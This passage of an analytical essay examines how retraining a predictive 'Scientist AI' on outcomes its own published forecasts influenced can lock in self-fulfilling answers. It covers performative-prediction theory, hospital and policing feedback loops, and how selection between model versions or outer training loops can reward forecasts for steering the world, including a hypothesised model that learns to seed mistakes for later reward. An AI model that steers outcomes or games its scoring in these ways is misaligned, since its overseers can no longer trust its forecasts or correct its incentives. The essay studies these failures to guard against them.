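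The old records also become a smaller part of the data. Five years of records from months without forecasts would make up half the data after five years of publication, but only a fifth after twenty. If developers gave recent data more weight, the old records would have even less influence. Later observations would not correct a wrong answer about a month without a forecast, because every new month has one.

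The scaffold would create some exceptions by withholding answers to prevent harm, but these cases would not be representative. A network that learned only from them could mistake the risk in unusually sensitive situations for the usual rate when no answer is released.

An error here would also weaken the scaffold's check for harm. Suppose the designated harm is a shortage. A Predictor using the region-only rule would give 25% for region B with or without a release, which implies that publishing has no effect. The true figures are 25% with a release and 15% without, so the scaffold would miss a ten-point increase it is meant to detect.

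### What the design's protections block

The learned dependence could return despite three protections in the Scientist AI design: interventional queries, blocked gradients and a Predictor with no memory between questions. Each helps, but none supplies the missing information about region B.

Training on interventional queries targets the mistake with the prize and the frog. It is less useful for choosing between the region-only, echo and true rules, because each gives a clear answer to an interventional question. For a forecast of 0.40 in region B, their answers are 25%, 40% and 34% respectively.

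Bengio and colleagues suggest generating some of the practice questions from sampled causal models. Exact sampling would include each rule in proportion to its posterior weight, and the network would learn to express the right uncertainty. If the sampling favoured the echo rule, the network would learn the echo rule. From the toy cases they also propose, a network could learn that forecasts sometimes change outcomes, but not how strongly pharmacies in region B respond.

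The restriction on gradients addresses a different danger, that the network could learn to choose answers that make its simulated forecasts easier to get right. A gradient indicates how to change each weight in a network to reduce its error. When training simulates the effects of a released answer, Bengio and colleagues require that no gradient pass back through that answer into the Predictor. They also describe a way to split the training loss into one part for explaining the past and another for predicting the future. The second part uses the network's explanations of the past as fixed numbers that it cannot alter.

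By the second run, however, the first Predictor's forecasts and the shortages that followed are in the past. The network learns from them through the part of the loss for explaining past records. Gradients flow normally there, because otherwise the network could learn nothing from those months. Blocking gradients therefore removes an incentive to shape simulated outcomes but does not remove the confounding in real ones.

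The lack of memory between questions would hinder a plan that needed many coordinated answers, but it does not prevent the network from estimating what it will say, since the weights contain whatever it learned from its predecessors' forecasts. The estimate may even be easier without memory, because the Predictor then gives the same answer whenever it receives the same question and makes the same calculation.

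The formal framework allows a better solution. It has variables for the answers of every Predictor, including earlier ones, so a causal model can represent the first Predictor's forecasts as causes of later shortages. But estimating how strongly those forecasts affected shortages requires a record of them and some variation in them that did not come from the risk itself.

### Evidence from hospital models

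The closest real setting is medicine, where hospitals use risk scores to decide whom to treat and later update the scores from patient records. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyses what happens when a hospital replaces an old score with one fitted to data collected while the old one was in use. The old score estimates a patient's risk under ordinary care. The new score estimates the risk when doctors have seen the old score and acted on it, but doctors no longer see the old score once the new one replaces it.

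Suppose a drug makes emergency admission more likely, and a risk score correctly reflects this. Doctors see the high scores and take patients off the drug, so fewer of those patients need emergency care. An analyst who fits a new score to the original prescriptions and eventual outcomes will underestimate the drug's danger. Liley and colleagues make the same point about influenza. Widespread vaccination can make the disease look so mild that a naive analysis suggests vaccination is unnecessary.

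Their results are mathematical, with constructed examples rather than hospital data. They show that a better fitting method can produce worse performance in use, because each new score changes the conditions in which the next one must work. They also attribute naive updating to analysts treating the old score's errors as a sign that the patients or the disease have changed, when the errors came from doctors' responses to the score. Combining old and new records could help separate these causes, but the researchers warn that this usually requires observing patients more often.

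Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) estimated how large the damage could be in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*. Using data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, they simulated doctors who followed the models' advice to different degrees and gave treatments of different effectiveness. They set the models to identify 90% of the patients who would have the bad outcome, then measured specificity, the share of other patients whom a model correctly leaves unflagged.

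| Simulated use | Result |
|---|---|
| Retraining a mortality model once after use | 9% to 39% loss of specificity |
| Building a mortality model after a kidney-injury model had been in use | 8% to 15% loss of specificity |
| Using both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that newly trained models did worse than the original in every scenario. The mechanism resembles Liley's drug example. A patient arrives with signs that used to precede death, the model raises an alarm, and doctors save the patient, so the records link those signs with survival. Using one model can also make another less reliable, even if the two predict different outcomes. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes a model that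 helps doctors prevent sepsis and some of the deaths it would have caused. A later model for predicting death then trains on those altered outcomes, even though no mortality model was in use before it.

The admissions were real, but the doctors' responses were simulated, so the losses depend on assumptions about how often doctors follow advice and how well it works. Vaid and colleagues also tested only yes-or-no classifiers on tables of patient data. A Predictor that could use treatment notes might infer that an intervention had saved a patient. The study shows that one round of retraining can substantially degrade ordinary models, but its percentages can't be assumed to apply to a Scientist AI.

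Retraining can also work well when the model did not cause the change. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* simulated six years of use for a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017. Without retraining, the model had an average AUROC of 0.875, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen admitted patient above a randomly chosen patient who was not admitted 87.5% of the time. Retraining every six months raised the average to 0.893. Retraining is the wrong response if the model's own success caused its performance to fall, but a developer who had seen results like these might reasonably retrain after any fall.

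In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin (2025) argued that self-fulfilling predictions of high risk are harder to detect because they remain accurate, so there is no falling score to alert anyone. They describe an employment office that keeps its best training courses from people a model has rated as likely to stay unemployed. Those people then stay unemployed, and officials may take the model's accuracy as proof that nothing could have helped them. Swiss data suggested otherwise, because high-risk workers stood to benefit most from the most effective courses but had been less likely to get them.

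Zezulka and Genin therefore object to making self-consistency the goal when a prediction is meant to guide a decision. They want models to predict what would happen under each available choice. For the health agency, the model would give the risk in region B as 25% if a forecast is published and 15% if it isn't. The settled records contain the 25% figure but not the 15% one.

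## Where repeated retraining settles

Suppose that the health agency in region B retrains its Predictor at regular intervals. Each new version reports the shortage rate from the latest period, which is long enough to measure that rate exactly. The first forecast is the no-release rate of 0.15, and the region still follows the rule 0.10 + 0.60q. The forecasts are then

0.15, 0.19, 0.214, 0.228, 0.237, 0.242, …

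and they approach 0.25. The distance left after k rounds is 0.10 × 0.6ᵏ, so the fifth retraining brings the forecast within one percentage point of the limit. At 0.25 retraining changes nothing, because that forecast produces shortages in 25% of months.

The final forecast is perfectly calibrated, so comparing forecasts with outcomes would show no error. However, it is 0.10 above the no-release rate, so region B would have about 15 shortages over five years instead of 9.

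Publishing an accurate forecast causes the extra shortages, however the agency arrives at it. Region B has only one self-consistent forecast, 0.25, so a Predictor that already modeled how pharmacies respond would have released it at the start. Retraining reaches 0.25 in steps, even if the Predictor never models why shortages are becoming more common.

### Stable points and optimal points

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such sequences in *Performative Prediction* (2020). It starts with a map from a model's parameters, θ, to D(θ), the distribution of records that people would collect while that model was in use. In region B, the model's only parameter is the forecast q, and under D(q) a shortage occurs with probability 0.10 + 0.60q.

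A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on a record z. For shortage forecasts it can be the squared error (y − q)², where y is 1 in a month with a shortage and 0 otherwise. Retraining picks the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model caused:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θₜ)

A stable point is a model that has the lowest average loss of all models on the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. An optimal point is a model that has the lowest average loss when each model is scored on the data its own deployment would produce.

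Developers can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on current records and seeing whether it changes. They generally cannot tell from those records how a different model would do after release. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, in which "what we hear doesn't challenge our beliefs".

For a yes-or-no outcome, the average squared error has two parts:

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

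Here p is the probability of a shortage once q is public. The first part is the error in the forecast, which is zero when the forecast is self-consistent. The second is the uncertainty in the outcome itself, which is largest when p is one half and disappears when the outcome is certain. An optimal forecast may include some error if that makes the outcome easier to predict.

| | Region B: 0.10 + 0.60q | Wholesalers: 0.60 − 0.50q |
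|---|---|---|
| Shortages with no forecast | 15% | 60% |
| Stable forecast | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Shortages it produces | 25% | 40% |
| Optimal forecast | 0 | 0.425 |
| Shortages it produces | 10% | 38.75% |

With the wholesalers, the optimal forecast and the perfectly calibrated one are nearly the same. In region B, the optimal forecast is a zero probability of shortage. That forecast is false, because shortages would still occur in 10% of months, but its average squared error is 0.10, compared with 0.1875 for the perfectly calibrated forecast.

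Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, studied this trade-off for forecasts with a linear effect on the outcome. When a higher forecast makes the outcome more likely, the optimal forecast is exaggerated toward 0 or 1. If the slope of this effect is at least one half, as in region B, where it is 0.6, the optimal forecast is exactly 0 or 1.

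The optimum happens to help patients in region B, but its definition doesn't take their welfare into account. In a region where the shortage rate was 0.30 + 0.60q, the stable forecast would be 0.75 and the optimal forecast would be 1. Using the optimal forecast instead of the stable one would raise shortages from 75% of months to 90%. Consequence-invariant training is meant to stop a Predictor from preferring forecasts because of such effects, so the stable point is the relevant one for a Scientist AI.

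### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

If two models differ by a distance d, the data distributions they cause differ by at most εd, where ε is the sensitivity. The theorem measures the difference between distributions by the average distance that probability must travel to turn one into the other.

Strong convexity, γ, is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. The higher γ is, the less the best-fitting model tends to move when the data change. Smoothness, β, is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss can change when a record or the model changes. If β is high, a small change in the data can change the slope a lot, which can move the best-fitting model further.

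Under these limits, changing the released model by d shifts the data by at most εd, which changes the slope of the next loss by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most (εβ/γ)d. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two sequences of models closer together, so all of them approach the same stable point. After k rounds, a model's distance from that point is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times its starting distance.

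In region B, the slope of (y − q)² with respect to q is 2(q − y), which changes by 2 for each unit of change in either q or y, so β and γ are both 2. The sensitivity is 0.6, because a change in the forecast changes the shortage probability by 0.6 times as much. The theorem's upper bound on the remaining distance is 0.6ᵏ times the original distance, the same rate as in the sequence above.

Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions does not hold. In one counterexample, the loss is linear instead of strongly convex, so the best model always lies at one end of the allowed range. Retraining then alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however weak the model's influence is. This matters for a Predictor because a neural network's loss is generally not strongly convex in its weights. The theorem does cover region B, but only because the single parameter there is the forecast itself.

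Limited data add noise. With 60 months of records per round, region B's forecast would keep moving but would usually stay within about seven percentage points of 0.25, because the response pulls it back after each chance error. The version of the theorem for limited samples requires a sensitivity below half of γ/β, and region B's sensitivity of 0.6 is too high. This version also requires a number of records that grows exponentially with the number of variables in each record.

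Real people's responses may also break the sensitivity condition. *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, a statistics blog post signed by Jessica, gives the example of a person who supervises a model's decisions. If an update contradicts what that person expects, they may stop trusting the model and decide everything themselves. A small change in the model would then cause a large change in the data.

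The theory also assumes that releasing the same model always produces the same data. But pharmacies might come to trust a forecast that keeps coming true. If their response strengthened from 0.60q to 0.80q, region B's stable forecast would rise from 0.25 to 0.50 without any change in the medicine's supply.

### Other slopes and older data

When forecasts prevent the outcome, retraining overshoots. The shortage rate for the wholesalers' medicine is 0.6 − 0.5q when the published forecast is q, so successive forecasts are 0.6, 0.3, 0.45, 0.375, 0.4125 and so on. They alternate above and below 0.4 and settle there, 0.20 below the no-release rate, which means publication has prevented a third of the shortages.

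With a slope of −1, the forecasts would not settle. Under the rule 0.9 − q, they would alternate forever between 0.6 and 0.3 instead of reaching the self-consistent answer of 0.45. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a sudden jump at one half, like the earlier Covid-19 case. It has no stable point, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0, although one half is an optimal point.

With a slope of +1, retraining no longer pulls forecasts toward a limit. If region B's shortage probability were 0.10 + q, each retraining would raise the forecast by ten percentage points until shortages became certain. With a slope above +1, a self-consistent forecast can exist, but retraining moves nearby forecasts away from it.

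In a smoother version of the panic-buying example, the shortage probability is 20% for forecasts up to 30% and 80% for forecasts above 70%, and it rises in a straight line between them, with a slope of 1.5. Forecasts of 20%, 50% and 80% are all self-consistent. But a first forecast of 52% leads to 53%, then 54.5%, 56.8% and 60.1%, and reaches 80% after seven rounds. A first forecast of 48% falls to 20% just as quickly. A four-point difference in the first forecast therefore determines whether patients face a shortage in one month out of five or in four out of five.

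Keeping older records, as the Scientist AI design does, makes the forecasts approach their limit more slowly. Suppose each round in region B adds as many months of data as there were before forecasts began, and the Predictor reports the average over all of them. Its first four forecasts are 0.15, 0.17, 0.181 and 0.188, and they reach only 0.208 after ten rounds. The limit is still 0.25, but getting within one percentage point of it takes more than 400 rounds instead of five.

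The forecasts also stay too low until they converge. After the tenth retraining, the agency publishes a forecast of 0.208, and shortages follow in 22.5% of months. The survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mentions work that speeds up convergence by reusing data from earlier releases more carefully.

### What retraining favours

Most of this theory treats a model's influence as small. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asked what retraining does when the influence is large. He split the average outcome into a stable signal s, which does not depend on the model, and a part proportional to the prediction:

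average outcome = s + bq

If b is not 1, the stable point is s/(1 − b), and repeated retraining converges to it when b is between −1 and 1. Suppose the stable signal s is 0.04 in region A and 0.10 in region B, and b is 0.6 in both. The forecasts then settle at 2.5 times the signal, which is 0.10 for A and 0.25 for B. They still rank the two regions correctly.

Hardt considers this reassuring for systems that only need a ranking. If 90% of a click depends on where a platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, repeated retraining eventually leads to a ranking by quality. It doesn't preserve the absolute numbers in the same way. This matters for a Scientist AI because its users want probabilities and its scaffold compares them with thresholds. Region B's 25% is a correct probability given that the prediction is published, but it no longer measures how fragile the region's supply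 is.

Even the ranking depends on the regions responding to forecasts in the same way. Suppose region C follows 0.06 + 0.80q. Its stable signal is lower than region B's, but its forecast settles at 0.30, above B's. Hardt's formulas allow the influence to vary between cases, and he notes that the stable point may then no longer align with the stable signal.

When the influence is strong and positive, he suggests adding a penalty on large predictions, δq², to the loss. Each new prediction becomes (s + bq)/(1 + δ), and the predictions converge for any positive b below 1 + δ. However, the penalty makes them less accurate. With δ = 0.5, region B's forecast would settle at 0.11 while shortages occurred in 17% of months. The penalty would also conflict with the Scientist AI design, which requires the posterior to be the only minimum of the training loss.

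A Scientist AI can recover the influence from three successive forecasts. In region B, the forecast rises by 0.04, from 0.15 to 0.19, and then by 0.024, to 0.214. Dividing the second rise by the first gives the influence, b, as 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 × 0.15 from 0.19 then gives the stable signal, 0.10. An agency could do this after two retrainings, without waiting for the forecasts to settle.

The method requires precise measurements and forecasts that are still changing. The chance variation in five years of monthly records is larger than either rise. The method also assumes that nothing else changed in the meantime. Its result, 0.10, is the rate when the agency publishes a forecast of zero. The rate when the agency publishes no forecast, 0.15, still has to be estimated from months in which it published nothing.

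### When every answer confirms itself

Hardt's results need a stable signal. In an example by Bengio and colleagues, over a wide range of answers, there is none. A marker moves along a number line, one step up or down at a time, and a system publishes the probability q that the next step will be up. Publication makes the answer true:

P(up if q is released) = q, for q between 1/4 and 3/4

Answers below 1/4 produce a probability of 1/4, and answers above 3/4 produce 3/4. For an answer q between 1/4 and 3/4, the inequality printed in the paper gives a probability of 1 − q, which would make only 1/2 self-consistent. The probability must be q for the paper's conclusion that every answer from 1/4 to 3/4 is self-consistent to hold.

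Bengio and colleagues use the example to show that a perfectly consequence-invariant Predictor cannot steer the marker toward position 10 from both sides if the prior treats all released answers as equally likely. Under that prior, up and down are symmetric, so the Predictor must lean upward at position 5 exactly as much as it leans downward at position −5, and must answer 1/2 at zero.

They do not expect a trained network to have this symmetry exactly, because its errors can favor one direction. Suppose the first Predictor mistakenly predicts a 0.6 chance of an upward step at every position. Once the system releases that prediction, 60% of steps go up, and after 100 steps the marker is on average 20 places above its starting point. If the prediction had been 0.4, the marker would have been on average 20 places below it. The second Predictor is trained on records in which 60% of steps go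 up, so it also predicts 0.6. That prediction is now correct, and further retraining will preserve it.

After that, the answer changes only through sampling error. With 100 fresh observations per round, the measured rate typically differs from the true one by about 0.05. If the second Predictor measures 0.64 and releases it, 0.64 becomes the true probability. In region B the response would pull the answer back toward 0.25, but here nothing corrects it, so the errors accumulate. After ten rounds the answer would typically have moved by more than 0.1. If developers kept all the old records, each new batch would count for less, and the answer would settle near whatever value the early data gave.

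The mirror symmetry would not bring the answer back to 1/2, because the symmetry depends on the prior over released answers, as Bengio and colleagues point out. If the prior were concentrated on one self-consistent answer, the posterior would match that answer and still count as invariant. Years of records in which the system released 0.6 can give a later Predictor a similar prior. Up and down are then no longer equally likely futures, so the symmetry no longer applies.

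### Has the data already made the choice?

Nobody chose 0.6 in this example, but the 2026 design uses the scaffold's audited criteria to make such choices. Besides predicted harm, those criteria can include calibration on the existing dataset and how closely a candidate satisfies the self-consistency condition.

The scaffold can apply these criteria only if it detects that it has a choice. To check, it queries the Predictor about what would happen if each candidate answer were released. A Predictor that had learned the true rule would accept every answer from 1/4 to 3/4. The scaffold could then pick 1/2, the answer that commits to least about the future, which is how LawZero's non-technical overview suggests breaking ties.

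But if the system has always released 0.6, the records fit every rule of the form 0.6 + b(q − 0.6). Suppose that the Predictor gives equal weight to the true rule, with b = 1, and to a rule under which its answers have no influence, with b = 0. Its estimate of the probability of an upward step is then

0.6 + 0.5(q − 0.6)

This equals q only when q is 0.6. Any other weights also give a single solution unless b averages exactly 1. A Predictor that reports its uncertainty accurately would therefore give a single self-consistent answer, the one already in use. The scaffold would have no alternatives to choose from, so an auditor reading its records would find no choice to review.

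Suppose the forecast for the panic-buying medicine settled years ago at 0.8, and the Predictor gives equal weight to the true response and to a constant 80% risk. For a forecast of 0.2, it averages 20% and 80% and predicts a 50% risk. The scaffold then rejects 0.2 as inconsistent, even though publishing it would have brought shortages down to 20% of months. Preferring the least harmful self-consistent answer does not help, because 0.2 never becomes a candidate.

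A looser test would restore some choice over which answer to release. If the scaffold accepted a mismatch of up to five percentage points, it could release anything from 0.5 to 0.7 in the random-walk example. It would still reject 0.2 for the medicine, where the mismatch is 30 points. But calibration on the existing dataset would favour the old answer, since no other answer has a record of coming true. The audited criteria can affect the choice most before the first release, or when the Predictor has good evidence from elsewhere about how people respond.

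### Predictive policing

Early records can have the same influence when a forecast changes only what people observe. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. What the officers find then enters the records used for the next decision.

Their model is an urn in which red balls represent recorded incidents in one area and black balls represent those in another. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines where the only officer goes, and the ball returns to the urn. If the officer discovers a crime, the urn gains another ball of that colour. They generously assume that the officer discovers crime at its true rate in both areas.

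Even if both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value rather than at one half. The probability distribution of that value depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If the urn starts with three red balls and two black ones, the final share of patrols in the red area averages 60%, but could easily be 40% or 80%. An officer who instead picked an area at random each day would gather records showing that the two rates are equal.

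When two areas have different crime rates, even 10% and 11%, the model eventually sends every patrol to the area with the higher rate. Each crime recorded there leads the model to send more patrols, which then record more crime.

Reports from residents soften the effect because they arrive regardless of where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues estimated daily drug crimes in two Oakland neighbourhoods at 3.69 and 2.82, so patrols in proportion to crime would go to the first neighbourhood 56.7% of the time. Using only crimes that officers discovered, the urn sent all patrols there. Ensign and colleagues' equations give a share of about 60% when residents' reports and officers' discoveries have equal weight. This is much closer to 56.7% but still too high.

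They also found a way to correct the records. If 90% of patrols go to one area and 10% to the other, the system discards 90% of the incidents officers discover in the first area and 10% of those they discover in the second. The remaining records are then proportional to the true crime rates. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people they were more likely to sample.

In simulations, the corrected urn settled around the right shares. Ensign and colleagues then applied the correction to PredPol, a commercial policing program, by filtering its input and leaving the program unchanged. Across 300 year-long runs with simulated crimes, PredPol's uncorrected allocations fluctuated wildly and missed the true ratio, while the corrected ones fluctuated around it, though still with a lot of noise. The researchers warn that the correction may fail if discovered and reported crimes do not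 reflect actual crime.

The correction works because patrols in this model affect which crimes are recorded but not how much crime occurs. The correction would not lower region B's settled forecast, because every recent record there comes from a month with a published forecast, and discarding any random share of those months still leaves a shortage rate of 25%.

Weighting could help with the stock inspections in the earlier example if the agency knew how likely it was to inspect each region. A shortage found in a region with a 10% chance of inspection could count ten times as much as one in a region that inspectors always visit. But the agency sent no inspectors to regions with forecasts below 30%, so weighting cannot recover the shortages that went unrecorded there.

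## Whether retraining on consequences rewards steering the world

Retraining can preserve an answer that came true only because people heard it, without favouring answers for making themselves come true. In the random-walk example, retraining preserved a mistaken answer of 0.6, but it would have preserved 0.4 just as well. Training rewards steering only if some part of the process favours one answer over another because of what releasing it causes.

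In Region B, retraining raises the forecasts from 0.15 to 0.25, where they settle, and their average squared error grows as they rise. A published forecast of zero would have a lower error (0.10 instead of 0.1875), so the forecasts would move toward zero if retraining rewarded the model for influencing outcomes.

### What a single update rewards

The reason is the way training assigns credit. An ordinary gradient measures how the squared error (y − q)² would change if the forecast q moved and the outcome y stayed the same. Averaged over many months, it is

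2(q − p)

where p is the probability of a shortage once q is public. This is zero whenever q = p, so training stops at a self-consistent answer.

But moving q also moves p, by b times as much. A gradient that included this effect would be

2(q − p) + b(1 − 2q)

In region B, where b is 0.6, the first term is zero and the second is 0.30 at a forecast of 0.25. Lowering the forecast would therefore still reduce the error, so training would push the forecast down to zero.

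The second term is the incentive to steer. Supervised training leaves it out because it treats y as a fixed label. Reinforcement learning includes it if developers treat each forecast as an action, score it after the outcome and make high-scoring forecasts more likely. This update rewards anything that raised the score, including the forecast's effect on the outcome. Training on outcomes that a model's answers influenced therefore creates an incentive to steer only if the update also credits the answers for that influence. Training only on answers that nobody had read would remove the influence itself.

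Retraining by gradient steps also differs from a wide search over forecasts. Suppose that in the panic-buying example, shortages occurred in 40% of months without stockpiling and 95% with it. Suppose also that forecasts of 40% and 95% were both self-consistent. Retraining that started at 40% would stay there. A procedure that released many forecasts on trial and kept the most accurate would choose 95%, because its average squared error is 0.0475, compared with 0.24 for the 40% forecast.

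A capable network might search internally for self-fulfilling answers, and it could work out that they exist without ever seeing one in its training data. Fornasiere and colleagues concede that a predictor which accounts for its own effects "may have an incentive to impact the world". One version of this worry is that training would favour networks that settle on whichever self-consistent answer is easiest to predict.

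When the records are fixed, training doesn't reward a network for favoring patterns that are easier to predict. If 70% of recorded months followed one pattern and 30% another, a network would gain nothing by treating the easier pattern as more common, because it would get the proportions wrong. Fornasiere and colleagues also propose training the network only on questions about what the probability would be if the system gave a specified answer, regardless of the answer it would actually give. The network then estimates a probability for each candidate answer and doesn't choose among them.

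### The rule against using consequences

The argument that training gives a Scientist AI no reason to steer the world begins with a rule from Bengio and colleagues about the training signal. The loss, the way each update changes the network, and the choice between versions saved during a run must not reward, penalize or rank a Predictor for the effects of releasing its answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired. Training may penalize a Predictor for misjudging how many shortages a forecast of 0.40 would cause in region B, but not because releasing the forecast caused shortages.

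The formal test swaps equally probable futures, for example by reversing every future coin toss, and relabels a Predictor's answers to match. Training passes if the relabelling leaves the Predictor's loss unchanged and the correspondingly relabelled update is just as likely as the original. An objective that rewarded upward steps would fail, because swapping up and down would change the score. The exact posterior passes because the swap changes neither the prior nor the dataset.

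Invariance can be a strong constraint. In a variation on the random walk, the marker moves on a ring instead of a line and starts at a random position. Swapping the coin tosses that chose the start can turn any position into any other, so an invariant Predictor cannot steer the marker to a particular position.

The protection is weaker where the futures are not interchangeable. On the line, the mirror swap leaves position zero where it is, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that steering toward zero from both sides is compatible with this symmetry. A Predictor could answer 3/4 when the marker was left of zero and 1/4 when it was right of zero. Each answer would be self-fulfilling, and the average squared error on those steps would be 0.1875, compared with 0.25 from always answering 1/2.

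The mirror swap cannot detect a reward for this kind of accuracy, because a correct forecast scores the same whether the step goes up or down. Other swaps might detect it, but Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how much protection the available swaps give in general. They describe the formal condition as hard to test from a network's behaviour and leave its exact relationship to the plain rule for future work.

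The argument also assumes that a later run only explains the records it receives. This holds for the gradients. The second Predictor cannot make last year's shortages easier to predict. The first Predictor's answers could have done so, but its training is over, so it is not rewarded for the second one's lower loss.

Retraining can reward steering across runs only if something carries over from one version of the model to the next in proportion to its success at forecasting. The dataset carries over, but it includes months whether their forecasts failed or succeeded. Developers' decisions about which designs to keep could reward steering, because they often depend on how well the forecasts did.

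### Selection between versions

Suppose developers try two versions in two regions that both follow region B's rule, 0.10 + 0.60q. They plan to keep the version with the lower average squared error after release.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Published forecast | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Months with a shortage | 25% | 13% |
| Average squared error | 0.1875 | 0.1195 |

Version 2 understates the risk by eight percentage points but still scores better, because its forecast makes the outcome more predictable. It would win about nine out of ten five-year trials. Neither training run needs to have used any information about consequences, because the developers' comparison of the two versions includes the forecast's effect on the outcome, which the gradients left out.

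Here the selection happens to reduce shortages. In regions that follow the earlier rule 0.30 + 0.60q, it would favour exaggerated forecasts that cause more shortages.

Developers could catch Version 2 by comparing its forecasts with the actual shortage rate, because it would predict three shortages in five years and about eight would occur. This check doesn't help when several forecasts are self-consistent. In the stockpiling example, forecasts of 40% and 95% are both perfectly calibrated, and choosing the forecast with the lower squared error still favours 95%.

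The passages describing the design differ on whether it forbids such a comparison. The formal requirement of Bengio and colleagues covers the loss, the update rule and the choice of saved versions within a training process, but does not mention choosing an architecture for the next run. Their introduction also excludes deployment outcomes that "shape the selection of future Predictors". A developer who keeps a design because its released forecasts came true therefore violates the stated aim. An audit of the training code alone would not reveal this, because the auditor would also need to know why the developer kept that design and dropped the others.

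A developer may select on consequences without intending to, and others can do it too. A health agency does so when it renews its contract with whichever supplier had the most accurate forecasts.

How much such selection can achieve depends on what the next version inherits. Suppose developers choose one of ten independently trained versions, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of having some trait. The chance that the winner has it is then at most ten in a million. If the next ten versions start from the winner's weights, selection can build on that gain in each round. The Scientist AI design starts from random weights. If developers do that for every run, the next version inherits the architecture, training settings and data, but not the weights. Complicated habits should then accumulate more slowly. A simple habit could still persist, such as making forecasts too extreme because of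 a training setting, and that would have been enough for Version 2 to win.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020) provides the best direct evidence on selection. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied learners that could improve their scores by changing their own future data. They called an incentive hidden if it existed but the learning method did not lead the learner to act on it. They tested whether changing the method, without changing the loss or reward, could reveal a hidden incentive.

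In one test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if its forecast for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number stops varying in the next round. Forecasting just over 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the current squared error but makes the later task easier.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the program half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. The researchers trained the program to maximize only the current reward, so it should always defect.

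With ordinary training, learners almost never acted on the hidden incentive in either test. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners in large populations then often acted on the incentive, and more frequent replacement made this more common. Another outer training loop, which optimized the total reward over several steps, also produced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Such outer loops can reward later benefits that the inner training doesn't count.

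Population-based training led to cooperation even when replacement happened after every step. The researchers' explanation was that a program cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and so receives the reward for that earlier choice.

The same correlation can mislead a learner with no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards and usually picks the one with the higher estimate. In 10 of 30 runs it kept cooperating most of the time, but this required planting a memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that artificial start, it always learned to defect. A Predictor does not choose answers by estimated reward, so the result does not transfer directly, but it shows that removing the outer loop is not always enough.

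Their remedy, context swapping, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment, so a learner that makes the next round easier benefits whichever learner arrives next, not itself. This brought the results of both tests close to those of ordinary training, although up to 20% of moves were still cooperative in populations of ten with replacement at every step. None of the Q-learning runs ended in mostly cooperative behaviour.

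Context swapping failed as a remedy in a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Recommending an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who liked the top article became more likely to return. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and changed the mix of readers faster. These extra changes appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weak models could not exploit the incentive. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the extra changes. The researchers thought it was unsuitable here because the copies of the service became different from one another, so the best recommendations in one could be wrong in another.

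A health agency could try context swapping by rotating Predictor versions among regions, so that no version is scored on a market its own earlier forecasts shaped. But this would not fix the two-version trial above, where each forecast affects the same month's outcome that developers use to score it. Rotation also requires regions that are similar and separate, and regions are not separate if everyone can read the same forecast.

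The online post *AI Mistake Seeding* applies the same reasoning to language models that learn from another AI's ratings. If a corrected mistake earned a higher rating than an answer that was right from the start, ordinary training might teach a model to correct mistakes without teaching it to make them. But an outer loop that discarded the worst models after each stage could favour models that gave up reward early to gain more later. The post presents this as a possibility, and the experiments by Krueger and colleagues make the mechanism plausible, though they used far simpler learners.

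### Retraining on a model's own actions

Douglas and colleagues studied a different way that prediction can lead to goal-seeking. They took a model that predicts what players do, had it predict which moves usually appear in winning games, and played those moves. They then retrained the model on the resulting games and repeated the process.

A card game shows why the first version plays badly. In each of three rounds, a player chooses a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners start with a heart, so a model that imitates winners usually starts with a heart too. When the model does start with a diamond, it plays two more and wins. But its first move reflects the mistakes of the original players, who usually failed to follow a first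 diamond with two more.

If each new version learns from the previous version's wins, the chance of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5, and approaches 1. Douglas and colleagues proved this convergence, which requires the first model to give every move some chance.

They also trained a small model on every possible game of noughts and crosses and had it play against random opponents, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. When the model went first, two rounds of retraining raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83 with an instruction to win, and from 0.57 to 0.77 without one. However, the measured gap between its play with and without the instruction did not shrink consistently, and the proof establishes that kind of coherence only in the limit.

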